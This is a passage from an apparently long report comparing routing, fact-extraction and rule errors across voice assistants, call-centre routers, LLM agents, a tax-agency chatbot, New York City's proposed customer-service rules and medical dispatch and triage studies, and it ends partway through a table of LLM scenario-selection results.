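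Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez ran small tests in which they deliberately mumbled part of a request. When they asked Siri to call someone and mumbled the name, it asked whom to call. When they asked Google Assistant for directions to a street and mumbled the street's name, it gave directions to the user's home. Both assistants picked the right task, but Google Assistant substituted a stored address for the street, an extraction error that a distracted driver might not notice.

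Newer voice agents also seem to have trouble with details. *EVA-Bench* (2026) compared seven systems that pass a transcript to a language model, and found that those that transcribed key details more accurately also completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). But the systems also used different language models, and a developer who chooses a good recogniser may well choose a good model too, which could explain some of the correlation.

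*EVA-Bench* also reports that errors in such details, including swapped and missing characters, were the dominant failure in every model it evaluated. This finding appears to be about the agents' spoken replies, since the benchmark cites it as the reason for measuring speech output. A caller who hears a wrong confirmation code cannot tell that it is wrong.

In software agents built on language models, picking a tool resembles routing, and filling in its arguments resembles extraction. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub up to mid-2025. They put a bad choice of tool in a plan under planning, which accounts for 5.9% of the failures, and a correct tool with malformed arguments under execution, which accounts for 77.3%.

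Both stages include other problems, so bad arguments are not necessarily thirteen times as common as bad choices. Failures of outside services and tools make up 26.3% of all the reports, and the agent did nothing to cause many of them. Tool misuse accounts for another 14.9%, but this category includes invented arguments, so it does not isolate the choice of tool either.

The reports also over-represent failures that developers can see, such as malformed arguments. When Li and colleagues applied the same scheme to 397 failures described in research papers, planning accounted for 24.9% and execution for 30.7%. They warn that neither set shows how common the failures are in use. The distinction is still worth recording because the remedies differ. A clarifying question can elicit a missing fact, but Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking the candidates better when several targets look plausible.

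### Which meanings of "dominant" the counts support

The evidence gives limited support to the claim that misrouting is the most frequent failure. The largest error category in both the Alexa homes and Sarikaya's figures included misrouting, but it also included other kinds of error and made up only 32% and 24% of errors, respectively. Speech recognition errors were the most common kind among reworded requests. Nobody has shown that misrouting accounts for most failures in a deployed voice assistant.

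The evidence on harm is weaker still, because these studies measure annoyance and trust at most. Goetsu and Sakai (2020), in *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures May Cause Different Degrees of Frustration*, asked 30 people, nearly all of them students, to use a voice-operated calendar. One task was to rename an event "Christmas". Alexa converted the word to December 25, and the calendar then picked the wrong intent. Average frustration on this task was 4.40 out of 5, compared with 2.73 on a task that was not designed to cause a failure. A third task, designed to cause needless fallbacks by making requests match no intent, scored 3.97, which was not significantly different from the score for the misrouting task.

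Ranking failures by their effect on trust gives a different order again. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 failures from users and combined a survey with interviews. Trust fell more sharply when an assistant kept listening after the user had finished. People were more forgiving when it misread an ambiguous request and tended to blame themselves, so some users will not report a misroute as a fault.

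The evidence is better that misrouting is the hardest failure for operators to notice. Fallback logs leave out confident misroutes, and Amazon's annotators found topic and intent errors harder to identify than speech errors. Users do better, though in the calendar study they failed to mention 18% of all failures. Calculated from the published percentages, the figure was about 19% for wrong intents and 12% for requests that matched no intent, so wrong intents were only a little less noticeable to users.

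Hardly any evidence shows whether misrouting is the failure engineers could reduce the most. Schneider and colleagues tested better classifiers, but only on requests that had already triggered a fallback, and they did not measure whether users then got what they wanted.

Rule errors are almost absent from all these counts. A timer or a weather report needs very few rules, so designers have little to get wrong once the request has arrived. The studies compare routing errors with errors in speech recognition and fact extraction, but they cannot show how common routing errors are relative to rule errors in a system whose scripts make difficult decisions.

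## How often do phone and chat systems send people to the wrong place?

Misroutes can be counted more cleanly on phone lines that only direct calls than on voice assistants, because choosing a destination is nearly all those lines do. Published error rates range from about 6% of calls, for an early router working from perfect transcripts, to 25 or 30% of first choices on ordinary touch-tone menus.

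### A bank's call router in 1999

In *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing* (1999), Chu-Carroll and Carpenter described a router for a bank's call centre, which asked callers an open question about where to direct their call. They first studied 4,497 calls handled by human operators. In these calls, 21% of callers named a department, 73% described what they wanted to do, and the other 6% were less direct, such as a caller who had heard from a friend that this was a number for buying cars. The operators asked for more information in about 20% of calls, usually because a phrase such as "car loans" fitted more than one department.

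The researchers trained the router on 3,753 transcribed calls to 23 departments. For each department they pooled everything its callers had said, reduced the words to their root forms, and removed fillers and very common words. They then kept the terms that came up often enough to be useful, which left 420 single words, 275 pairs and 62 triples.

A term gets more weight if it points to fewer departments. If it occurs in calls to $d(t)$ of the $n$ departments, its weight is

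$$\log_2 \frac{n}{d(t)}$$

"Stop payment" came up only in calls to Deposit Services, so its weight was $\log_2 23$, or about 4.5. A word that callers to all 23 departments used would have a weight of zero.

These weighted counts give each department a vector, which is a list of numbers. A new request gets a vector too, in which a pair of words counts twice as much as a single word and a triple four times as much. The router compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they point the same way. Some departments need a higher cosine than others before a match is reliable, so the researchers fitted a separate curve for each department $d$ to turn the cosine $x$ into a confidence score:

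$$\text{Conf}_d(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_d x + b_d)}}$$

The constants $a_d$ and $b_d$ come from the training calls. On 307 unambiguous requests, this step raised the share of correct first choices from 92.2% to 93.5%.

If exactly one department scores above 0.2, the router transfers the call to that department. For "I am calling to apply for a new car loan", Consumer Lending scored 0.913 and the next department 0.070. If no department passes the threshold, the call goes to an operator. If several do, the router tries to ask a question.

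The router builds its question from the same vectors. When a caller says "Loans please", both Consumer Lending, which handles new loans, and Loan Services, which handles existing ones, pass the threshold. The router subtracts the request's vector from each department's vector and finds the 30 terms closest to each difference, since adding these would move the request towards that department. Of the 60 terms it finds, 27 can combine with "loan" to make a phrase in its vocabulary, and 18 of those would settle the destination if the caller said them. Eleven of the 18 are types of loan, so the router asks, "For what type of loan?" If the caller answers "Car loan", both departments are still possible, and the router next asks whether the loan is an existing one. When no suitable term is left, an operator takes the call.

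### What the 93.8% leaves out

The paper's best-known result is that the router passed 10.2% of calls to an operator and directed 93.8% of the rest correctly. The results as shares of all calls were as follows.

| Input to the router | Right department | Wrong department | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 84.2% | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Speech recogniser's output | 80.8% | 9.9% | 9.3% |

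Chu-Carroll and Carpenter report that speech recognition reduced correctly routed calls by 4%, which is 3.4 percentage points. But wrong routes nearly doubled and slightly fewer calls went to an operator, so the confidence threshold didn't catch the extra errors.

The recogniser got about 23% of words wrong by the paper's main measure and about 30% by the standard one. Routing suffered less than these rates might suggest because the recogniser did better on the terms the router used. It missed 12 to 17% of those terms, and the caller had not said 1 to 6% of the ones it produced.

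An earlier AT&T router, which the paper cites for comparison, had a similar weakness. With human transcripts, raising the share of calls it did not route from 10% to 40% increased its accuracy on the rest from 84% to 94%. With recognised speech, going from 12% to 40% increased accuracy only from 78% to 83%. Operators would have had to take another 28% of all calls for that five-point gain. The AT&T system had different callers and 14 destinations, so its accuracy is weak evidence of which router was better.

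Chu-Carroll and Carpenter tested the bank router on recorded calls, so no caller heard its questions. They tested its first choices on 389 calls and its questions on 157 others, in which a human operator had asked for more information, and then combined the results. A question counted as correct if it asked for the same kind of information as the operator's question and the caller's recorded answer led to the right department. The researchers had only transcripts for these 157 calls, so they call their overall result for recognised speech a rough upper bound on performance.

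The bank had nearly 100 departments, but the experiments covered only the 23 that had received more than ten calls. Requests for the other departments would have been out of scope, and the results don't show how the router would have handled them.

### Menus and operators also misroute calls

A router's error rate should be compared with that of whatever it replaces. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter's impression from their transcripts, which they did not check with a formal count, was that the bank's human operators misrouted 5 to 10% of calls or more, and that some operators did much worse than others. Some of the router's apparent errors in the 157 follow-up calls may therefore have been the operators' errors, because the "right" department was the one the operator had chosen.

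*A Comparative Study of Speech in the Call Center* (Suhm, Bers and colleagues, 2002) compared a touch-tone menu with a speech system on a working phone line. Most callers heard the usual menu, while a random subset were asked to say briefly why they were calling. The speech system looked for key words in the answer and sent the caller to a specialist agent or an automated service.

| | Touch-tone menu | Spoken request |
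|---|---|---|
| Callers | 95,904 | 3,759 |
| Made a selection or gave a reason | 75.1% | 88.5% |
| Correct at the first decision | 70–75% | 78% |
| Average time to route the call | 35.9 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

The accuracy figures are close, and the 70–75% seems to be a typical range for well-designed menus rather than a measurement of this one. The groups differed more in how many callers used the system at all. In the menu group, 24.9% of callers immediately pressed 0 to get out of the menu. If the accuracy figures cover only callers who made a selection or gave a reason, about 69% of all callers in the speech group were on the right path after the first step, compared with 53 to 56% in the menu group. The speech system had to repeat its question more often because it sometimes found no key words, but it was still more than twice as fast on average.

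Some callers find phone menus much harder than others do. In *Automated Telephone Answering Systems and Aging*, Delude (2002) asked 22 university students and 22 older people to complete one task on each of six phone systems. Among the students, 82% completed five or six tasks, compared with 32% of the older group. Half of the older group completed only one or two. Both groups ran into similar problems, but the older people usually could not recover after a mistake. The only voice-operated system had the highest success rate, although it required more choices than four of the five menus. Because the study tested only one voice system, on one task, the voice interface may not be the reason for the higher success rate.

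These comparisons weaken one version of the routing claim, because a new front-end that sends 10% of callers to the wrong place may still misroute fewer callers than the menu it replaced. The change in misrouting matters to callers, but so does whether the new system makes a wrong choice harder to notice, since someone who presses the wrong button on a menu has at least heard the options.

### A language model on an invented phone menu

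Companies rarely publish their phone menus or recordings of their callers, so *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones* (Rojas-Galeano, 2025) used language models to create substitutes for both. One model drafted a menu with 23 endpoints for a fictitious telecom company. A second wrote ten requests for each endpoint, 230 in all, and then three paraphrases of each request, with filler phrases and small grammatical mistakes. A third, GPT-4.1 mini, read each request and returned the sequence of keys the caller should press.

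The model received the menu in one of two forms. The descriptive form contained the full wording of every menu level, as a caller would hear it. The flattened form was a list of endpoints, each with its key sequence and a short label.

| Menu format | 230 original requests | All 920 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened list | 89.13% correct | 86.52% correct |
| Descriptive menu | 81.30% correct | 77.07% correct |

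Flattening the menu reduced errors on the original requests from 18.7% to 10.9%, without any change to the model or the menu options. Software can do this automatically, so the improvement takes little effort.

With the flattened list, about a quarter of the errors also came from one endpoint, mobile device support. The model correctly routed only 20% of the 40 requests meant for that endpoint, which accounts for about 32 of the 124 errors. The menu is probably part of the cause, because it offers "mobile device support" next to "call and text issues" and a mobile technical representative, and a caller whose phone has stopped working could reasonably choose any of them. Rojas-Galeano suggests using such confusions to find redundant menu options. Merging these endpoints, or asking callers a question to distinguish them, might help more than a better model.

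The 89% is not directly comparable with the 93.5% that the bank's router achieved on transcripts in 1999, although both systems chose among 23 destinations. The bank's router was trained on thousands of real calls, while the language model had no examples. The bank's calls also went mostly to a few departments, which made the task about as hard as choosing between seven equally common ones, whereas the invented requests were spread evenly over all 23.

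The test is weak evidence of error rates on a real phone line. It involved no speech, every request had a matching endpoint, and the prompts didn't let the model decline or ask a question. GPT-4.1 mini was also a small model, much less capable than those available in late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but it would still have to choose between overlapping endpoints.

### The US tax agency's chatbot

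The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested a chatbot that the IRS's collection service introduced in December 2021 for people who owe tax or have not filed a return (*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026). The chatbot gives prewritten answers on a fixed set of topics and does not use generative AI. Users can click through prepared options or, in the English version, type into a search box.

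In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 of the scripted paths and found that 29 (14%) needed improvement. Some led to a broken link, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. For "Debit Card" it showed the opening options again, and for some other terms it displayed computer code.

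Typing worked far worse than clicking, as the routing argument would predict. But the 83% figure is not a misrouting rate, because it combines unrecognised terms with poor answers to recognised ones. TIGTA also does not explain how the auditors chose the terms or how often taxpayers use them. Repeating the opening options is a fallback that the user can at least see. The 29 faulty paths are evidence against the routing argument, because they are failures in the fixed scripts, even though anyone could have checked every link before taxpayers used it.

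Selecting the wrong options in the chatbot could also limit the help users got from a live employee they reached through it. The options determined whether users could verify their identity, and employees may not discuss a tax account with an unverified person, so users who chose wrongly could get only general answers. In March 2025 the agency began testing a way to verify people during the chat, so that verification would no longer depend on their earlier choices.

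The agency's records cannot show how often its chat system sent people to the wrong place. They contain 635,684 outcome codes for live chats in 2023 and 2024, but only 613,056 chats, because employees sometimes entered several codes or none. One report listed an employee as handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. Subject to these errors in the data, the auditors classed 54% of the chats as unresolved. Of these, 40% ended before an employee joined, 37% ended in a disconnection and 24% ended with advice to phone the collection line.

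The 54% isn't a misrouting rate either, since managers attributed it to long waits and unverified users. The "resolved" category can hide misrouting because it includes people whom an employee referred to another part of the agency. A taxpayer who arrived in the wrong place and had to start again elsewhere could therefore count as resolved. The chatbot asks users whether its information was helpful, but officials told the auditors they did not collect or review the answers. The agency agreed to all nine of the audit's recommendations and says it has corrected the links and the search terms.

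### What a wrong route costs

The mildest consequence of misrouting is a transfer. In the 2002 field comparison, each avoided misdirection saved about 164 seconds, the time callers needed to explain themselves again to another agent. The speech system saved 19.4 seconds of routing time per call, so one extra misdirection cancelled the savings from about eight calls. An equally fast router that misdirected an additional 12% of callers would have saved no time.

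A person who answers at the wrong department can usually recognise the mistake and transfer the call. An automated workflow cannot do this unless it is designed to, so the caller may have to ring back. According to the IRS audit, people with unresolved chats must start another chat or phone the agency, but the audit does not report how many did so and eventually got help. The tests of the 1999 router and the 2025 language model stopped once the system had chosen a destination, so they also do not show how many misrouted people eventually got help.

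Other callers give up. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an anonymous comment to New York City officials from a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes shouting at an AI phone system just to leave a message about a prescription. For an insurance or dosage problem, the customer could otherwise only visit in person or go without the medicine. This is one unverified complaint, and the fault may have been a missing script for taking messages. It still shows that an abandoned request on an ordinary customer line can do more than waste time, even if the stakes are usually lower than in ambulance dispatch.

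Abandoned requests can also make a system look better than it is. Companies often judge chatbots by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up after several irrelevant answers improves this figure just as much as one the chatbot helps.

In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, chatbot users resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes, according to Brinsa's account of New York City's justification for its proposed rules. Misrouting may explain part of the gap, but a chatbot can also identify a billing dispute correctly and not be authorized to issue a refund.

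### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City proposed rules for automated customer service. They would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service system leaves all or "substantially all" of the communication to technology (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that the rules would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots and would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person.

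One provision comes close to regulating misrouting directly. It would bar businesses that promise customer service from repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them irrelevant or wrong information. A single misroute would presumably not break the rule. Sundaram gives the fines as $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. Brinsa adds that violators would owe restitution to the customers they harmed.

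The right to a human is weaker than news summaries suggest. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people quickly to a human agent when a chatbot cannot fulfil their request. In Brinsa's more detailed account, a business that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule but could try to prove otherwise. The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", to a queue with an estimated waiting time. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback.

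Businesses would also have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The count of returning customers could reveal some silent misroutes, because a person wrongly recorded as helped may soon return. But it would also include people with a new question and miss anyone who gave up or tried another channel. The required logs would record whether a customer reached a person but not whether that person solved the problem, according to Brinsa's summary for the site Chatbots Behaving Badly.

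The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and the start date depends partly on how many comments it receives. The one-step exit would be a useful protection against misrouting because it would work however badly the system had understood the request. But customers have to realise something is wrong before they use it.

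## In medicine, does harm come from the wrong protocol, the wrong facts or the rules?

A wrong route on a customer service line mostly wastes time, but on an ambulance line it can delay stroke treatment. Medicine is also the best field for comparing misrouting with other failures, because staff have long sorted patients by fixed protocols and researchers have checked the results against later assessments.

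In several of these studies, staff chose the wrong protocol in about a quarter to a third of cases, but many of those patients still got the right urgency. Wrong facts and coarse rules seem to cause at least as many wrong priorities as wrong protocols do. The main exception is the catch-all protocol for vague complaints. In one Belgian audit, most of the callers who got too low a level of care under such a protocol should have been assessed under a different one. Nearly all of this research counts wrong priorities without tracking which patients were harmed, so it only partly shows where harm comes from.

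### Choosing one protocol from a list

Ambulance services use two main dispatch designs, according to *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, common in English-speaking countries, gives the call-taker scripted questions. Criteria-based dispatch, common in the Nordic countries, relies more on the call-taker's experience in the interview. In both, the call-taker assigns each call one chief complaint from a list, so a person does the job of the language front-end.

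In the scripted system, the call-taker first asks the caller to say exactly what happened. The caller answers freely, and the call-taker matches the answer to one of 37 protocols (Clawson, Scott and colleagues, 2013, *Outcome Accuracy of the Emergency Medical Dispatcher's Initial Selection*). The call ends up with a code made up of a number for the complaint and a letter, from A to E, for the severity (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025, *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*). Code 6D, for example, means breathing problems with severe distress. A table then turns the code into a response, such as an ambulance with lights and sirens.

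A call-taker who picks the wrong protocol number has misrouted the call. A wrong letter in the code may come from a wrong answer, which is an extraction error, or from the rules that turn answers into letters. It is a rule error if the code is right but the table assigns too slow an ambulance response.

Many European emergency departments use the Manchester Triage System. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* describes how a nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts, such as "Headache" or "Wounds", and works down its list of signs, called discriminators, from most to least urgent. The first sign the patient has sets the longest acceptable wait, from 0 to 240 minutes. Picking the chart is routing, and judging which signs are present is extraction. A discriminator gives the same urgency on every chart, which limits the damage from picking the wrong chart.

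Researchers usually report two kinds of error in rating urgency. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Under-triage is more dangerous for the patient, but over-triage ties up ambulances and doctors that someone else may need.

### Right protocol, right urgency

The measured accuracy of call-takers' protocol choices depends on which calls a study starts from. Clawson and colleagues started with 393 patients whom call-takers in Salt Lake City had placed under the diabetes protocol. Diabetes had caused the emergency in 279 of them (71%). The other 29% may not be errors, because most of these patients did have diabetes and the call-taker could not test their blood. The study leaves out diabetic emergencies that call-takers placed under other protocols. Six of its seven authors worked for the organisation that certifies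 the protocol's users.

*Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* starts instead from patients who turned out to have had a stroke. Call handlers at an ambulance service in north-east England gave 51.5% of them the main stroke code. Counting any mention of a suspected stroke in the call record raises the figure to 76.8%. So for about a quarter of the patients, the handler recorded the suspicion but the call ended on another code. These codes are assigned at the end of the questioning, so the strokes given another code could reflect a wrong pathway, a wrong answer or a wrong rule.

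Four other studies report both the choice of protocol and the final urgency. Belgium's national phone number 1733 is for people who need care outside office hours and are not in mortal danger. In *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) listened again to a sample of 164 calls that operators had put under "unwell for no clear reason" and another of 202 calls from 18 more specific protocols. In *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018) gave 28 written cases to 361 trained nurses in Brazil.

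The other two studies are Swedish. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017), actors phoned 53 call-takers with scripted emergencies. The call-takers used the established protocol, Medical Index, for half of their calls and a prototype, RETTS-A, for the other half. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) compared the dispatchers' decisions on over 20,000 real calls with the ambulance crews' assessments. Both studies scored the choice of medical condition, which is roughly equivalent to the choice of protocol.

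| Setting | Right protocol or condition | Right urgency or level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenmakers and colleagues, catch-all protocol | 64% | 68% |
| Schoenmakers and colleagues, specific protocols | 62% | 77% |
| Souza and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 78% |
| Torlén and colleagues, Medical Index | 76% | 54% |
| Torlén and colleagues, RETTS-A | 71% | 48% |
| Torlén Wennlund and colleagues, dispatchers without a nurse's help | 66% | 51% |

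In the Belgian and Brazilian studies, staff chose the right urgency more often than the right protocol, so some patients must have been given the right urgency under the wrong protocol. The Swedish call-takers chose the right urgency less often than the right condition, so some of their urgency errors must have had a cause other than choosing the wrong condition.

For the specific Belgian protocols, choosing the wrong one made almost no difference to whether callers reached the right level of care. About 75 calls were under the wrong protocol, and 57 of them (76%) still reached the right level, compared with 100 (79%) of the roughly 127 under the right protocol. (The paper describes 27 calls as having the wrong protocol and the right level, but its totals add up only if those calls had the right protocol and the wrong level.) Operators sent 87% of these callers to an out-of-hours family doctor,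 so different protocols often led to the same service.

Among the Brazilian nurses, the number of charts a nurse got right accounted for only 16% of the variation in how many urgency levels she got right, while the number of correct discriminators accounted for 77%. On this measure, the facts mattered far more than the protocol. The comparison somewhat favors discriminators because they set the urgency directly, so some link is built in. A wrong chart can also lead a nurse to a wrong discriminator. But the nurses chose the right discriminator in only 59% of cases and still got the urgency right in 78%, so many of their wrong discriminators led to the right urgency level.

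Dispatch for severe strokes shows the same kind of tolerance for wrong codes. *Cortical symptoms described in emergency calls* examined 157 calls about patients with a suspected blockage in a large brain artery. Dispatchers gave 69 of them (44%) a code other than stroke, most often unconsciousness, a fall or cardiac arrest. Yet 90% of all the calls got an immediate response with lights and sirens. A wrong code may still do some harm, because ambulance crews prepare for the condition they expect and call-takers use the code to decide what first aid to explain.

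### Catch-all protocols

A wrong choice seems to matter more when the call ends up in a protocol for vague complaints. In the Belgian catch-all sample, the researchers agreed that 104 of the 164 calls belonged there. Four of those callers (4%) got too low a level of care, compared with 13 of the 60 (22%) whose calls belonged in another protocol. Over-triage was about equally common in both groups, at 23% and 20%. Under-triage was probably more common among the misrouted calls because a general protocol lacks the questions that would reveal a specific danger, but with only 17 under-triaged calls, the size of the effect is uncertain.

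Some of what looks like poor routing by operators was due to missing protocols. The researchers found that 51 of the 164 callers had used a key word that the operator missed, but for another 37 the system had no suitable protocol, for instance for fever in adults or high blood pressure. In an earlier test, operators had put 30% of all calls under the catch-all. That share fell to about 6.5% after the designers added protocols for common complaints and trained the operators.

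The American dispatch system has a similar protocol, number 26, for a "sick person". IAED Journal's *Protocol 26*, published for dispatchers who use the system, warns that they fall back on the protocol when a caller's description confuses them.

*Medical dispatchers recognise substantial amount of acute stroke during emergency calls* provides the clearest evidence that such a choice slows the response. Dispatchers failed to recognise 897 strokes and coded 419 of these patients as having an "unclear problem". Only 35% of the 419 got the highest priority, compared with 69% of the other missed strokes. However, these 419 patients may also have had milder or more unusual symptoms, which would have been hard to rate correctly under any code.

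Hospitals have the same difficulty. *The presentational flow chart "unwell adult" of the Manchester Triage System* (Brutschin, Kogej and colleagues, 2021) covers five months of emergency visits in Bonn, where nurses used the "unwell adult" chart for 7.8% of patients. Of the 41 patients on this chart who later died in hospital, 34% had received one of the two most urgent ratings, compared with 76% of those who died on the other charts. The study doesn't show that the nurses should have picked another chart, and a patient who dies of cancer weeks later may not have been urgent on arrival. But 3.6% of the "unwell adult" patients died in hospital, against 1.5% of the rest, so a vague complaint doesn't mean the illness is minor.

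### When the protocol is right and the priority is wrong

The Swedish simulation allows a rough estimate of how much the choice of condition can explain. Some calls with the right condition must have had the wrong priority, and their share is at least

$$P(\text{right condition}) - P(\text{right priority})$$

With Medical Index, call-takers chose the right condition in 492 of 646 calls and the right priority in 349. At least 143 calls therefore had the right condition without the right priority, which is 48% of the 297 calls that lacked the right priority. For RETTS-A, the minimum share is 44%. The true shares could be much higher, because a call-taker can also reach the right priority from the wrong condition.

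The study could hardly detect a bad rule, because the experts who set the correct answers read the full script of each call and applied the same two protocols. If a protocol gave too low a priority to a certain kind of chest pain, experts and call-takers would both have followed it, and the result would have counted as correct. The errors therefore show that call-takers missed a fact, misjudged one or misapplied the protocol. Torlén and colleagues conclude that both protocols need revising. A protocol that trained staff cannot apply consistently may well be badly designed, but that is a different fault from giving the wrong answer when they apply it properly.

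The gap in accuracy between the protocols is also less informative because all the call-takers had worked with Medical Index, while none had used RETTS-A. They got written material and a 30-minute meeting to prepare. RETTS-A also has four urgency levels, while Medical Index has three. When the researchers merged the top two levels of RETTS-A, its accuracy rose from 48% to 66%, above that of Medical Index. However, under-triage was much more common with RETTS-A before the merger, at 23% compared with 6% for Medical Index.

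The study of real Swedish calls used a more independent check, the assessments of ambulance crews who had seen the patients. But the crews rated urgency on a different scale from the dispatchers, and a patient can get better or worse before an ambulance arrives. The researchers also left out 3,237 reports in which the crew had simply recorded the same assessment as the dispatcher, which probably made agreement look worse than it was. So the wrong conditions and priorities in this study can't simply be counted as dispatchers' errors.

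Research on cardiac arrest shows more specifically how missing facts do harm. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, describes a study in which dispatchers who pursued the caller's stated complaint before checking breathing and consciousness took longer to recognise the arrest and start resuscitation instructions. In several other studies, dispatchers missed arrests because they never asked about breathing. A caller who reports a seizure may be describing the start of a cardiac arrest. If the dispatcher goes straight to questions about seizures, the protocol fits the caller's words, but the dispatcher has not checked the patient's breathing, which would show that the protocol is wrong.

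### When the rules are to blame

To measure the effect of the rules alone, researchers would have to change the rules while keeping the protocol and the facts fixed. The Quebec study by Nicoletta and colleagues comes close. Quebec uses the American system's codes but has its own table for turning them into priorities. The researchers scored the same codes from 96,099 ambulance calls under both tables, then checked the resulting priorities against the paramedics' later decision on whether the patient needed urgent transport.

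| Table applied to the same codes | Urgent patients rated non-urgent | Stable patients correctly rated non-urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's own | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| Standard American | 7.2% | 32.6% |

There were 19,487 urgent patients, so the standard table would have missed about 350 more of them. It would also have sent urgent responses to about 5,800 fewer stable patients. Since the call-takers' work is identical in both rows, the whole difference comes from the rules. Whether Quebec's table is better depends on how many ambulances the province has, because it sends around 17 extra urgent responses for each additional urgent patient it catches. The remaining 5.4% could come from any of the three sources, because nobody checked whether the call-takers had chosen the right codes.

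People often take evidence about children in emergency departments to show that the Manchester rules are poor. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2008) compared the system's ratings of 13,554 children at two Dutch hospitals with a separate five-level reference. The two agreed for 34% of the children. The system's urgency rating was too high for 54% and too low for 12%, and it missed 37% of those who needed a doctor within ten minutes.

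van Veen and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the system, because nurses at the same hospitals had usually given the same ratings as each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 for real patients. This argument has a gap, since two nurses can agree on the same wrong chart. The reference also relied on diagnoses, tests and treatments that nobody knew about when the child arrived, and it assumed that any vital sign missing from the record was normal. The 66% disagreement is therefore well above any plausible rate of rule errors.

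Fever gives better evidence. Ratings based on signs of fever matched the reference poorly, especially in older children. The analysis left out 1,714 children for whom nurses overruled the system, and fever was the deciding sign in 27% of those cases. A temperature is easy to measure, so presumably the nurses had the right fact and the rule treated it as too urgent. One of the hospitals later changed how the system handles children with fever. Ratings from the "worried parent" chart were right for only 19% of the children on it and separated urgent from non-urgent cases no better than chance, but the study can't show whether the chart had bad rules or the nurses should have used a different one.

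The results for children should not be generalised to the whole system. Simon, Schvartsman and colleagues (2022), in *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, reviewed later research and found some support for using the Manchester system with children. For adults, Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, analysed 355,135 visits to the Bonn emergency department. In every year from 2014 to 2023, a randomly chosen patient who went to intensive care had an 83% to 86% chance of having a more urgent rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not (counting ties as half). The charts, facts and rules together therefore worked fairly well. Auditors at the hospital check the chart and the discriminator separately in 2% of assessments, and records of this kind could be used to find where the remaining errors begin.

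### A language model that feeds clinical rules

Software makes it possible to swap one part of the process and leave the others alone. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, did this with MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads a patient's record and fixed rules choose the path through a treatment guideline. In slightly simplified notation, with $M$ for the model and $x$ for the record, it works as follows:

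$$(\hat{s}, e) = M(\text{read}, x, P) \qquad s = \hat{s} \cup F(e) \qquad O = R(s) \qquad y = M(\text{write}, x, s, G_O)$$

The model fills in a list of conditions $P$, choosing each value from a fixed set. For lung cancer, these conditions include tumour type, earlier treatment, whether the disease has progressed and any mutation that a drug can target. The model also copies out raw evidence $e$, such as tumour size, which the rules $F$ use to calculate the cancer's stage. The rule executor $R$ then takes the completed patient state $s$ and selects the permitted decisions $O$. Finally, the model writes a plan $y$ using only $G_O$, the part of the guideline for those decisions.

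The lung cancer guideline has nine treatment scenarios, and the rules test for them in a set order. If the cancer has spread, they check for a targetable mutation, then for progression after earlier treatment. If it hasn't spread, they check whether surgeons have already removed the tumour, and then use its extent and the state of the lymph nodes to determine whether surgery is possible.

In this design, rules select the protocol based on the facts, so a misroute can only come from a wrong fact or a wrong rule. For example, if the model misses a targetable mutation in a patient whose cancer has spread, the rules select a scenario for patients without that mutation. This looks like a routing error when only the chosen scenario is checked, but the fix belongs in the extraction step.

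In one of the paper's cases, missing a fact affected the recommendation less than failing to choose a scenario. Surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a targetable mutation, and one lymph node contained cancer. MedDEx recorded these facts, selected the scenario for treatment after surgery and recommended at least three years of the drug the patient's clinician chose. LCAgent, an earlier system, missed the affected lymph node but still named the right drug. MedAgents, in which several model "specialists" discuss the case, did not choose a scenario and suggested either chemotherapy or any drug of the right class.

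### Separating routing from extraction in MedDEx

Lu and colleagues tested routing alone by giving the rules and the model the same patient facts and the correct stage. They then compared the scenario each selected, out of nine, with the one implied by the treating clinician's plan.

| Who chose the scenario | All cases | Cancer had not spread | Cancer had spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given only a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
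| Model, also given the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Model, also told to reason step by step | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
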